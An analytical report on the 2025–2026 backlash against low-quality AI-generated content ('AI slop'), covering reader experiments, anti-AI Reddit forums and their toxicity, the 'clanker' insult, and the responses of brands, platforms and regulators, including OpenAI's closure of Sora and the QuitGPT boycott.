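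*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested how authorship labels affect readers' judgments of style. It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about an argument on a bus in 99 styles. The researchers had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them, then asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. People chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without labels and 47.8% of the time with correct labels. When the labels were swapped, so that the AI version was presented as Queneau's, they chose it 61.5% of the time.

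Swapping the labels therefore moved the result by 13.7 percentage points, although the text had not changed. Some of that shift may be due to respect for a famous author, because the labels named Queneau and GPT-4. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plain labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"), but only with language models as the judges. The models were even more biased against AI writing than people were.

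*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a more recent experiment, gave 254 people one of two very short stories, labelled as written by a human, labelled as written by AI, or with no author named. The labels made no reliable difference to average ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality. With roughly 85 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 6% drop, so it doesn't refute the larger study. Readers also enjoyed a story more when they thought more effort had gone into it, even when it was labelled as AI-written, which fits the complaint about low effort better than a blanket dislike of machines.

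In experiments like these, people report their opinions after reading, so researchers cannot tell whether a label changed what readers perceived or only what they were willing to say, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out. On a forum where everyone else is mocking AI, a change in what people are willing to say seems at least as likely.

So the label has some effect of its own, but a drop of about 6% is too small to explain the contempt in the comment threads. Most of the contempt must have other causes, such as the content, the setting or the company that recommended it.

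In 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 unlabelled pictures, 26 of them made with AI, and asked readers to identify the human ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people, who typically got 60% right. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite. Of those, 80% thought a human had made it, which amounts to more than a third of the people most hostile to AI art.

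Chen and colleagues also found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to say a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. The data cannot show whether they liked it because they thought it was human-made, or assumed that anything so good must be.

The blogger had chosen the AI pictures from work by people who make AI art, and had removed any with malformed hands or garbled text. The results show that people who despise AI art can love a good example of it, but not that anyone likes slop such as Shrimp Jesus.

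### The Monet that was real

On 12 May 2026 an anonymous conceptual artist called SHL0MS posted a picture of water lilies on X, claiming it was an AI image in the style of Monet. In the post, quoted in PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* (2026), SHL0MS asked people to describe, "in as much detail as possible", what made the picture inferior to a real Monet.

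Fortune (2026) reported that the picture was actually a cropped image of a genuine Monet, one of the *Water Lilies*, painted around 1915 and owned by the Neue Pinakothek in Munich. Thousands replied. One critic saw an "incoherent muddle of inconsistently saturated greens", and another wrote more than 700 words on what was wrong with it. A third, quoted in Futurism's *Paint It Funny*, compared it to an undergraduate's study from a museum visit.

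The result is very funny, but it did not come from an experiment. SHL0MS asked only for faults, and nobody put the same question to a second group who knew the picture was real. The artist also steered the conversation, according to an interview in Meier's *How SHL0MS Turned a Monet Water Lilies Painting Into Viral Performance Art*. Some people had replied that an image file could not be compared with a painting. SHL0MS developed stock answers to such objections, pressed people for detailed critiques of the image, and reposted the critiques in one place, so the people who looked most foolish were the most likely to be seen.

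The replies also don't show how many people recognised the painting, or suspected a trick and scrolled past. The post does show that some people, once told that a picture is AI, will find defects that aren't there. Some said that Monet's brushstrokes looked fake. A reverse image search would have identified the painting at once. SHL0MS's explanation for why these critics didn't run one was: "You do not reverse image search what you have already classified."

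The joke works only against people who claimed they could see the difference. Those who objected to AI copies of Monet on principle were wrong about this picture, but they have nothing to retract because their objection never depended on the brushwork.

### Artists wrongly accused

Artists can lose their audience when people mistake their work for AI. In December 2022, moderators of Reddit's r/Art forum banned the digital artist Ben Moran over a painting they thought looked AI-generated. Moran offered to show the working files, but a moderator replied that a serious artist should find a different style, because nobody would believe the work was not AI.

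In the blog test, according to figures from Chen and colleagues, people mistook human-made pictures for AI about 37% of the time and correctly spotted AI pictures about 58% of the time. In a feed of 100 pictures, 20 of them AI, viewers would at those rates suspect about 12 of the AI pictures and about 30 of the human-made ones, so roughly seven in ten suspicions would fall on human artists.

The real proportion is probably lower. The test-takers knew that many of the pictures were AI, which made them suspicious, and the blogger had left out the easy cases. Most people also keep their suspicions to themselves. But "it looks like AI" is a poor reason to ban someone, because where most work is human, even a fairly good judge will accuse a lot of innocent people.

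Writers face the same problem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, notes that readers can suspect any book on Amazon because they have no way to verify who wrote it. It also summarizes earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work. In the original experiment, humans wrote every text, including the ones labelled as AI. As slop spreads, readers may therefore trust human authors somewhat less, even when nobody accuses them of using AI.

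### The defence that most culture was always slop

Francesco D'Isa, an Italian art curator, argues in *The Idea of "AI Slop" Is Slop*, a December 2025 essay for The Philosophical Salon, that critics apply a double standard when they accept clichés from people as convention but condemn them as corruption when they come from machines. D'Isa had bought a wonderfully ugly souvenir in Naples and suspected that people would have called it AI slop if a machine had made it. Long before AI, Roman workshops turned out standard copies of Greek statues for villas and baths, and painters sold many views of Venice to tourists. D'Isa argues that the works in museums are the "surviving tip of an immense iceberg" of mediocre ones.

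D'Isa is surely right about the history, and the experiments give some support to the charge of a double standard. D'Isa also concedes that corporate control of the technology is the main issue and that worries about AI's energy use are "entirely legitimate", but adds that a few hours of streaming television can use as much energy as a complex generative run.

The argument works best against the complaint that slop is ugly. It barely answers the complaint of someone who has clicked "not interested" three hundred times. D'Isa chose to enter the shop in Naples and could leave when he wanted. A Roman workshop also had to carve every statue, which limited how many it could show to people who hadn't asked to see one.

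*The Thief of Virtue* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, rejects the focus on quality and describes "a crisis not of quality but of authenticity". If that is right, old kitsch is irrelevant to the objection, because a person made it. In Scientific American, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard takes a middle position, arguing that the word "slop" is useful for picking out bad work, but that people who call everything worthless will miss the AI art that is original and affecting.

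### The defence that slop meets a demand

Kommers and colleagues defend slop as a way to supply content too specialised to make affordably by other means. Their example is a child who would love a video of their father dancing wildly in his underwear, which no studio would make and the father would probably refuse to do.

They do not claim that every use is good. They also list employees who produce reports nobody believes in and dictators who need propaganda. When they say that slop has a social function, they mean that it does something for somebody, not that society is better off with it.

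In June 2026, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich replied directly in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, arguing that the dancing father is not slop by Kommers and colleagues' own definition. They argue that slop is supposed to lack any intent to communicate, whereas the child has a specific joke in mind, and that a private video would not flood anyone's feed. They add that nobody has asked the father. The point about intent is hard to answer. The point about flooding feeds is weaker, since the original definition allows for personal videos as long as the process can produce them in bulk.

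Nishal and colleagues also doubt that the demand is genuine. Platforms design their products to keep people watching, so the companies may have created the taste for endless content. This is a fair warning against treating views as proof of desire, especially when a recommendation system chose the video. But they do not explain how to tell authentic demand from manufactured demand, and some people plainly like slop. One Reddit user in Li and Banks' sample wrote "This is the AI slop that I want" about some AI-generated cats.

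The two sides also disagree about whether slop resembles kitsch. Kommers and colleagues expect critics to come to appreciate slop as they did Norman Rockwell. Nishal and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would rehabilitate spam. They argue that critics reconsidered kitsch because people shared it, argued about it and cared about it for years, while personalised slop gives each viewer something different. That description of slop fits the dancing father better than *Fruit Love Island*, which millions of people watched together. Reddit users joke about an "AI slop cinematic universe" with recurring characters.

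Their stronger argument is that slop can crowd out human work and damage the communities in which artists learn and find an audience, whereas kitsch borrowed from serious art without making it harder to produce. A chainsaw carver, for example, is harmed when customers can no longer tell his sculptures from fakes.

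## Anti-AI communities online: growth, hostility and action

Complaints about slop spread through the same feeds as the slop. Someone sees an AI-generated advertisement and posts it with a rude remark. Other people repost it with their own remarks, or "stitch" it on TikTok by opening a video response with a few seconds of the original. A hashtag lets strangers find these posts in one place. If enough people comment or share, the platform's recommendation system shows the complaint to users who follow none of the people involved.

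Some complaints about AI spread as social media trends. Prolific North's *My daughter deleted AI* describes one on TikTok, in which people set the question "If you had to choose: AI vs animals" to a clip from the musical *Hamilton*, with polar bears or dogs to make the answer obvious. The writer's 13-year-old daughter said that she and all her friends had deleted AI from their phones. TikTok counted more than 27 million videos using the sound, some of which may have nothing to do with AI. The writer expected many of the teenagers to reinstall the apps within the week.

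According to Meltwater and YouGov, individual creators wrote 92% of the top social media posts about AI, and news media wrote 8%. The theory of connective action would predict that individuals write most of the posts, but these figures include posts that praise AI.

Experiments on political content give some support to the common claim that recommendation systems reward anger. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to more extreme material. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested alternative rankings on people's real Facebook, X and Reddit feeds. On a 100-point scale, the average person felt about 40 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. The new rankings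 narrowed this gap by about 1.5 points, though the result could be due to chance. If anger about AI works like anger about politics, recommendation systems probably amplify it but do not create most of it.

### How many people use the hashtags

Nobody appears to have published a count that shows when #AISlop, #AntiAI or #StopAI grew on TikTok, Instagram or X, or which accounts were responsible. This is a serious problem for the seed claim, because without dates and accounts nobody can check whether the hashtags grew before the campaigns or whether their users later joined one.

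The only direct count of #AISlop comes from *AI-Generated Content Is Killing Brand Trust* (2026) by Brand24, which sells media-monitoring software. Brand24 found 228,200 online mentions of AI-generated content in May 2026. The word "slop" appeared in 79,700 of them, but the hashtag #aislop was used only 399 times. The hashtag #fuckai was used 34 times, and 33 posts used #idv_no_ai, the tag of players boycotting the game *Identity V* over AI in its marketing.

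These numbers are rough. They combine all platforms, and Brand24 gives two different totals for another hashtag, #aigenerated (564 and about 1,500). IBTimes UK put #aislop in its headline, but even if the true figure for the hashtag were ten times higher, the great majority of people writing about slop would still not be using it.

The phrase "AI slop" is better documented. Gaillot and Amarotti (2025), in *What the Rise of AI Slop Means for Marketers*, used software from their company, Meltwater, to search X, Reddit, blogs, news and other sources. They found 461,000 mentions in 2024 and about 2.4 million between 1 January and 20 November 2025, nine times as many as in the same months of 2024. By these figures, around 190,000 of the 2024 mentions came in the last six weeks of the year, or about 4,700 a day, compared with about 800 a day earlier in 2024 and 7,400 a day in 2025. The steepest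 rise therefore came before 2025, although "slop" did not become a dictionary's word of the year until the end of 2025.

Visibrain, another monitoring company, reported more than 475,000 mentions of "AI slop" on X, Instagram, TikTok and Threads in the 30 days to 18 December 2025, or about 16,000 a day (Von Mensenkampff, 2025). The busiest day was 11 December, with more than 37,000 posts, after McDonald's withdrew an AI-generated Christmas advertisement in the Netherlands. On X, many people who used the phrase added #supporthumanart and pointed readers to illustrators and photographers.

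The monitoring companies disagree about how angry these people were. Visibrain classed 28.9% of mentions of "AI slop" as negative, whereas Brandwatch classed 82% of mentions of "slop" that way. Brandwatch counted only posts to which its software had assigned a sentiment, which probably explains much of the difference. Because the word is an insult, software that rates most uses of it as neutral may be misclassifying them.

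### Videos for and against AI

TikTok and YouTube also carry a lot of cheerful content about AI. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* analysed about 25,000 videos from 2026, found by searching for words associated with liking or disliking AI. Language models classified the videos as embracing or resisting AI, and those embracing it outweighed those resisting it by about three to one.

The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because 43% of the "embracing" content consisted of AI memes and effects, such as dancing pandas. Without the memes and effects, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to one. People call much of this material slop, and one reader objected that a video with two million views would count as enthusiasm even if its comments were full of people typing "AI slop". The ratio also depends on the choice of search words.

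The breakdown of the hostile videos, weighted by views, is more useful.

| Subject of videos resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Creative theft and harm to art | 22% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Job losses | 13% |
| General hatred of AI | 13% |
| Threats to human survival | 8% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% |

Free Systems found "signs of real organization" among the artists, who used #noAI and #stopAIart, encouraged one another to commission human work, and coordinated requests for platforms to remove AI content. This is the best evidence that a functioning community formed around a hashtag, but neither hashtag is among the three that IBTimes UK named, and Free Systems does not report that the artists joined a campaign outside the platforms.

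### The growth of Reddit's anti-AI forums

Much better data exists for Reddit, where people have set up forums to oppose AI or defend it. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 forums, dating from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 15 June 2026. They classed 21 of the forums as "polarised": 15 against AI, four in favour of it and two where both sides argue. The other four, including r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI, cover AI in general.

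The researchers excluded deleted posts and posts with fewer than five words of body text. By this count, monthly posts in the polarised forums rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, a 38-fold increase. The largest anti-AI forum, r/antiai, was created in March 2025 and received 47,035 posts in its first 15 months, about a hundred a day.

The cleaning removed 61% of the posts in the polarised forums, mostly posts with no text beyond a title and perhaps a picture or link. In a forum such as r/FuckAI, which lost more than 90% of its posts, it probably removed memes and left mainly essays. The 38-fold figure therefore describes the growth of written argument, including argument by AI's defenders, rather than the growth of the backlash as a whole.

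Three of the 15 anti-AI forums have "slop" in their names, and together they received about a fifth of all posts before the data were cleaned. The artists' forum r/ArtistHate was larger than any one of them. Names are a crude guide to what members discuss, since people complain about slop in r/antiai too, but members evidently had other grievances as well.

Surges in posting coincided with events in the news. In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users made pictures of millions of people in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio known for its hand-drawn films. Posts in the polarised forums rose by 141% that month, compared with 43% in the general ones. Part of the increase may have come from r/antiai, which opened that month, though the row over the pictures may have drawn people to the new forum.

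Traffic in the polarised forums had its biggest percentage jump, 317%, in January 2023, when the forums were still tiny. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images sued AI companies that month, but traffic in the general forums also rose by 182%, so the lawsuits were not the only reason. If the lawsuits contributed, organised action was bringing people to the forums, the reverse of what the seed claim describes.

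### Hostility on both sides

Zhang and colleagues called a post toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would likely drive someone out of a discussion. Criticism of AI or AI companies did not count unless it became insulting. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, and a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled the full set. Measured against the researchers' labels, the model missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654. Nine of the posts it missed expressed contempt for AI content, often with the word "slop".

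| Type of forum | Toxic posts | Main targets of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | AI's critics (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | AI's supporters (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 24.7% | Both sides, about 40% each |
| All polarised forums | 30.0% | |
| General AI forums | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

It is unsurprising that forums for arguing about AI are ruder than other AI forums, and the two groups also differ in size and moderation. Multiplying the table's figures shows that nearly one in four posts in the pro-AI forums attacked AI's critics, while about one in seven posts in the anti-AI forums attacked its supporters.

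One forum, r/DefendingAIArt, contributed 94% of the pro-AI posts, and fewer than 10% of posts in the other three combined were toxic. When the researchers gave each forum equal weight, they found no significant difference between the sides. The data therefore does not prove that AI's supporters are nastier, but the researchers can be fairly confident that hostility is not limited to critics.

The forums also did not become steadily more toxic as they grew. From 2024 onwards, between 26.7% and 35.2% of posts in the polarised forums were toxic each month. The rate hardly changed during the Ghibli controversy, so newcomers were about as toxic as existing members.

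Each side has used Reddit's rules against the other. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI forum said they were banning AI supporters by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026, someone in a pro-AI forum asked why the forum had no bot to ban members of anti-AI forums. Other posters proposed reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators, coordinating their votes, or reporting AI images as spam.

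### "Clanker" and other insults

People have also invented insults for AI systems and their users. An "AI bro" promotes AI, and a "cogsucker" is attached to a chatbot. The most popular insult, "clanker", refers to a robot, a chatbot or anything else that uses AI. It comes from *Star Wars*, first appearing in a 2005 video game, and started to spread widely online in early July 2025, according to Gizmodo's *15 TikTok Videos About Clankers, a New Slur for Robots* (2025). By the end of August, posts about clankers had drawn hundreds of millions of views on TikTok and Instagram, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025).

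*Clanker stems from growing fatigue with AI technology*, an article in the school newspaper Harker Aquila, reports more than 26,000 posts under the "clanker" hashtag on TikTok and 5,000 on Instagram. Separate counts for each platform are missing for #AISlop.

It is unclear how many of these posts are really about AI. The Public's Radio's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025) describes a video with more than 7.7 million views in which a young Black man pretends that it is 2044 and his daughter has brought home a robot boyfriend. Many of the jokes similarly give robots the treatment that Black people and other minorities have received in America. A student interviewed by Harker Aquila thought that some people were using robots as an acceptable outlet for racial hatred. Rolling Stone India reported that it was hard to separate dislike of AI from the algorithmic boost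 that a shocking buzzword gets.

On Reddit's r/clankers, 84.1% of toxic posts targeted machines, but in the three largest anti-AI forums the most common target was people who support AI.

### What the forums discussed doing

Zhang and colleagues also looked for posts about taking action by searching the whole collection for 62 words and phrases connected with known tools and actions against AI. They used GPT-5.4-mini to filter the 23,913 matching posts, leaving 3,312 in which people proposed, shared, asked about or seriously discussed a concrete action. A post could therefore qualify even if nobody had acted. Of 465 discussion threads about nine of the tools, only 57 included a claim to have put one into use.

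Just over half of the 3,312 posts concerned detecting AI or protecting images. About 1,080 discussed detecting AI-generated work, mainly text, with programs such as GPTZero. Most of those came from the general forums, where over 40% of them mentioned schoolwork, so many of these "anti-AI actions" were about cheating on essays. Another 620 or so discussed tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, which artists apply to their pictures before posting them, to hinder AI training. A further 151 concerned data poisoning, or trying to corrupt the material AI models learn from.

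The posts rarely mentioned campaigns. They named QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, 15 times and PauseAI, an organisation that wants a pause in AI development, twice. They mentioned Change.org petitions six times. They mentioned Cara, a site to which artists moved their portfolios, more often, 62 times in all.

These figures are certainly too low, because the researchers searched mainly for the names of tools. Their list had only two terms for boycotts, "boycott" and "cara", and none for protests, marches or letters to politicians. The search would find a post urging people to join QuitGPT only if it contained a listed term, and would miss one that said "I've cancelled my subscription, see you at the march on Saturday".

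To estimate how much their search had missed, Zhang and colleagues ran the same analysis on 2,000 random posts that it had skipped, and 31 described an action. At that rate, the skipped posts would include about 14,000 that describe an action, roughly four times as many as the search found, though the sample is so small that the number could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 20,000. The search had caught nearly every post about protecting images but only 9% of those about opting out of AI training. Most of the missing posts probably come from the general forums, which are much larger. Nobody knows how many of them concern campaigns.

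Forum rules are another kind of action. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) notes that a number of Reddit's creative forums ban all AI-generated artwork. Among forums that support AI art, r/aiArt forbids users from questioning whether an image was made with AI, and r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated images.

The search does show that many people in the anti-AI forums were interested in defending their own work. An artist can use Glaze alone, without joining a group or attending a meeting. If such forums were a major source of recruits for the campaigns of 2026, there should be evidence in posts about marches, meetings and donations, but Zhang and colleagues did not search for those.

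### Does hostility hurt the critics?

Peter Coffin, who writes about political economy on Substack, thinks AI's critics are squandering public sympathy. Coffin (2026) argues in *Anti-AI's Cultural Moment Is Over* that people who claim to be defending humanity lose their moral authority when they abuse others. Worse, in Coffin's view, the movement has taught its members to treat cruelty as proof of conviction, so that the more viciously they attack a suspected AI user, the more they can imagine themselves protecting artists.

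Coffin's main example is a joke picture in a Facebook group for fans of the sitcom *It's Always Sunny in Philadelphia*. Some members decided that it was AI-generated and abused the poster, reportedly even suggesting suicide. The poster had made the picture by adding a sign to an old promotional photograph. Coffin's brother, a musician, faced similar accusations on Reddit until he released his individual tracks and footage of the recording sessions. The accuser turned out to be a less successful musician with a similar project.

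Both stories are believable, especially given how often people mistake human work for AI. Coffin concedes that not all opponents of AI behave this way and that opposing AI need not lead to it. Coffin's central claim is that onlookers are losing respect for the critics, but Coffin offers no survey or other measurement to support it. It is also hard to blame the abuse on the anti-AI movement in particular, because the Reddit data shows that its opponents are at least as hostile. Coffin could fairly reply that rudeness does more damage to people who say they are defending humanity.

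Zhang and colleagues tested something close to Coffin's idea that cruelty goes with commitment. When they compared people with similar numbers of posts in the same main forum, those who had posted about an action had about 31% lower odds of having posted something toxic. In the unadjusted figures, 27.4% of the 2,464 people who had posted about an action had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all 175,246 authors. But people who post constantly have more chances to do both, and nearly three-quarters of all authors had posted only once.

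Protective tools came up more often in forums where more of the abuse targeted AI's supporters, but within each forum the abuse and the discussion of tools tended to come from different people. This is evidence against the idea that the most abusive members are the most committed. Coffin's point about reputation still applies, because outsiders who have just been abused are unlikely to notice other members politely explaining how to install Glaze.

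Posts asking whether an AI detector works also count as "action" in this comparison, so the polite authors are not necessarily activists. Among the 676 authors who wrote both toxic posts and posts about action, the toxic post came first 46.9% of the time, about what chance would produce. This doesn't support the claim that people typically raged first and then looked for something to do.

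## What complaints and boycotts changed

Complaints about AI slop have persuaded some brands to withdraw an advertisement or a book, and several platforms now limit slop. The companies that build AI have conceded much less. The largest boycott of 2026, against ChatGPT, quickly won a concession from OpenAI, but its organisers were angry about political donations and military contracts, not slop.

### Brands that backed down and brands that didn't

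In November 2024, Coca-Cola released AI-generated Christmas advertisements based on its well-known 1995 film of red lorries driving through the snow. Many viewers found them ugly and lifeless, and mocked the stiff-looking people. The company used AI again for Christmas 2025, this time showing mostly animals. The complaints may have influenced that choice, but they did not persuade Coca-Cola to return to a conventional shoot.

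McDonald's Netherlands gave in to criticism within days and withdrew its AI-generated advertisement of December 2025, which called Christmas the most terrible time of the year and suggested hiding in a McDonald's until January. People disliked the gloomy message as well as the visuals, so nobody can tell whether the same film shot with actors would also have been withdrawn. The mockery didn't stop immediately, and by Visibrain's count, posts about "AI slop" peaked after the withdrawal.

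In March 2026 the publisher Hachette also withdrew the novel *Shy Girl* after allegations that AI had written parts of it, as Birchall (2026) reports in *Businesses are declaring war on AI slop*. The novelist denied using AI directly and said that an editor had put machine-generated passages into an early draft. If that is true, the novelist lost most from the withdrawal even though the editor had used the AI.

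The video game *Arc Raiders* sold well even though some players and reviewers objected to its AI-generated voices. The Swedish studio Embark released the shooting game in October 2025, and Embark's owner, Nexon, reported sales of more than 12 million copies by January 2026. That figure doesn't show how many more people would have bought the game with human voices throughout. The boycott of *Identity V* is too small and too poorly documented to provide evidence about sales.

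The companies that backed down had less to lose than those that didn't. McDonald's Netherlands gave up one seasonal film. Hachette gave up one book, and a publisher depends on readers believing that authors write its novels. Coca-Cola had made AI part of how it produces a global campaign, so backing down would have meant abandoning a method as well as an advertisement. Embark's game was a hit, and the AI voices were a small part of it. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody has compared how angry the public was in each.

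Niel Bornman, who runs a British division of the advertising group Publicis, told Birchall that brands "desperately want to avoid an AI-slop scandal". But he also said they are under pressure to use AI because they need a lot of content to stay visible in search results. Brands may therefore respond to complaints by using AI where customers are less likely to notice it.

### What the platforms did

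The platforms have responded in different ways, and some of their measures leave most of the work to the user.

| Platform | Main response | Effect on slop |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Refuses advertising revenue to mass-produced or repetitive videos | Stays up, but should earn less |
| TikTok | Labels some AI content and lets users ask to see less of it | Stays up, and some users see less |
| Pinterest | Labels AI images and lets users reduce them in some categories | Stays up, and some users see less |
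| LinkedIn | Demotes posts it classes as slop | Stays up, but reaches fewer people |
| Spotify | Removes bulk uploads and duplicate songs | Disappears if it falls into these groups |
| Substack | Lets readers scan a post for signs of AI | Stays up, and readers must check it |
| Meta | Labels some realistic AI content but otherwise treats slop like human work | Stays up and competes for attention as before |

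YouTube's payment rule most directly targets the motive for making slop. In July 2025 the company renamed its existing rule against "repetitious" content as a rule against "inauthentic" content and clarified that it covered mass-produced videos. AI videos were still allowed, and some could still earn money. Dan Conway, chief executive of Britain's Publishers Association, told Birchall that if nobody can make money from slop, the incentive to produce it "at such a relentless rate disappears". This is plausible for content farms, whose operators care little about what they make as long as it pays.

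Three months after the rule, Kapwing still found hundreds of slop-only channels among YouTube's most popular. Kapwing did not compare this with an earlier count, so the rule may have kept the number down. Its revenue estimates also cannot show how many of the channels YouTube had stopped paying. Neal Mohan made reducing slop a priority for 2026, which suggests that YouTube did not think it had solved the problem.

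TikTok added its control for AI content in November 2025, in the same menu where users can ask for more or less dancing or sport. Pinterest lets people reduce AI images in categories such as beauty and home decoration. These controls are closer to what the Reddit posters wanted than a "not interested" button. But users have to find the setting, and it only affects content the platform has recognised as AI.

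Spotify's numbers look much more drastic, but they count spam that includes an unknown amount of slop. The company removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in 12 months, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026). Some of these may not involve AI, because people can upload the same human recording many times without it.

Any measure that relies on AI-detection software will also catch some human work. Ivana Bartoletti, chief privacy officer of the technology company Wipro, is not a native English speaker and tends to write in short, direct sentences and bullet points. Bartoletti told Birchall that AI detectors frequently flag this writing as machine-generated. A wrong label on a holiday photograph is annoying, but someone who relies on LinkedIn to find work could be harmed much more if the platform stopped showing their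 posts.

### LinkedIn's slop button

LinkedIn had a bigger problem with AI-generated posts than most text-based platforms. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, classed more than 40% of LinkedIn's long posts as entirely AI-generated in July 2026. LinkedIn had contributed to this by building AI writing tools into the box where people write posts. It announced a crackdown on generic content around the time it added a "rewrite with AI" button.

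LinkedIn reduces the reach of suspected slop instead of removing it, and often only the poster's direct contacts can see it, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. The Next Web reports that the company claimed 94% accuracy for its detection system in early tests but published nothing on how often the system wrongly flags human posts.

That omission matters because the harm depends on how common slop is. Suppose the system correctly classifies 94% of slop and 94% of other posts. If 40 of every 100 posts are slop, it will flag about 41, roughly four of them wrongly. If only 10 are slop, it will flag about 15, more than a third of them wrongly.

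In July 2026, the professional networking site LinkedIn also gave users a button marked "seems like AI slop", adopting an insult from internet forums. 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* calls it odd that the company used this phrase instead of asking whether a post was AI-generated. The article presents the button as following 404 Media's earlier reporting on how much slop LinkedIn contained, although LinkedIn may have had its own reasons.

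LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said more than a million people clicked the button in its first two weeks. That is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, though many of them rarely visit. Srinivasan also said that views of posts LinkedIn classed as slop had fallen by 40% from a few weeks earlier.

TechSpot points out that the 40% covers only posts that LinkedIn had already identified as slop. Since LinkedIn was deliberately showing those posts to fewer people, a fall in their views mainly confirms that it had changed the recommendation system. The figure would be the same if the system missed half of all slop. LinkedIn has not published a more useful test, in which independent readers would judge how much slop was in random samples of people's feeds from before and after the change.

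Srinivasan said LinkedIn would replace "enhance your post", a feature that edits posts with AI, with one that only proofreads them. Among the platforms' responses, this is the clearest example of a company cutting back one of its own AI tools to reduce slop.

### China's labelling rules

Since 1 September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the files' metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and, if they suspect content is AI-generated, warn users even when its maker has not declared it.

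The backlash on English-language social media did not produce these rules. China had required labels on "deep synthesis", its official term for content such as deepfakes, since January 2023 if the material might mislead people. That was before "AI slop" was a common complaint anywhere. Chinese people's own complaints about fakes and fraud may have influenced the stricter version. Annoyance at poor quality is an unlikely motive, because the rules apply to AI content regardless of its quality.

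The European Union has chosen a similar approach. Birchall says the EU's AI Act will require many kinds of AI-generated content to carry a hidden watermark from December 2026. The watermark helps viewers only if platforms detect it and act on it, for example by labeling or filtering the content. Even a perfect label would not satisfy someone who already knows the heartbroken cat is AI-generated and wants to stop seeing it.

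### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, an AI video app that had alarmed Hollywood as well as people who were sick of slop. The decision looks at first like the backlash's biggest victory. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the company planned to end app and website access on 26 April and close the service for outside developers on 24 September.

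The reported reasons for discontinuing Sora were mostly money and computing power. Sora cost OpenAI about $1 million a day as its use declined, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that all the leading AI companies were short of computing power, and that OpenAI preferred to use its share for business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible public share offering, which made an expensive and unprofitable app harder to justify.

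Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar explanation. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes him as saying that he loved Sora and generated videos, but that the company needed to concentrate its computing power on "automated researchers and companies". The cost and the fall in use are enough to explain the decision, although an executive has an obvious reason not to credit critics.

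The backlash could still have contributed indirectly by reducing use, if people stopped opening Sora because friends mocked them for it. But they could just as easily have got bored, as people do with many new apps, and nobody appears to have asked them why they stopped. Either way, OpenAI remained committed to AI. It moved the computing power from making videos to building more capable AI, which some of the campaigns of 2026 regard as much more dangerous.

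### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began in January 2026, before the military deal that made it famous. Its organisers explained its origins in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting Donald Trump. The organisers thought the donations should have been a huge story. They told their friends, who said they would switch to another chatbot, and then made "an Instagram post or two", the first of which had 20 million views.

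On 27 February, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified work by the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had just refused the department's terms because it did not believe they would prevent the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. To many users, OpenAI seemed to have taken a contract that its rival had turned down on principle.

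QuitGPT now had a second grievance and a lot of publicity. It demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to technology companies' political funds, and that the company refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. None of these demands concerns slop, and the organisers told Psst.org that "we are not an anti-AI movement". QuitGPT overlaps with the anti-AI movement because it wants limits on two uses of AI, but a supporter can meet its main request by paying a different AI company.

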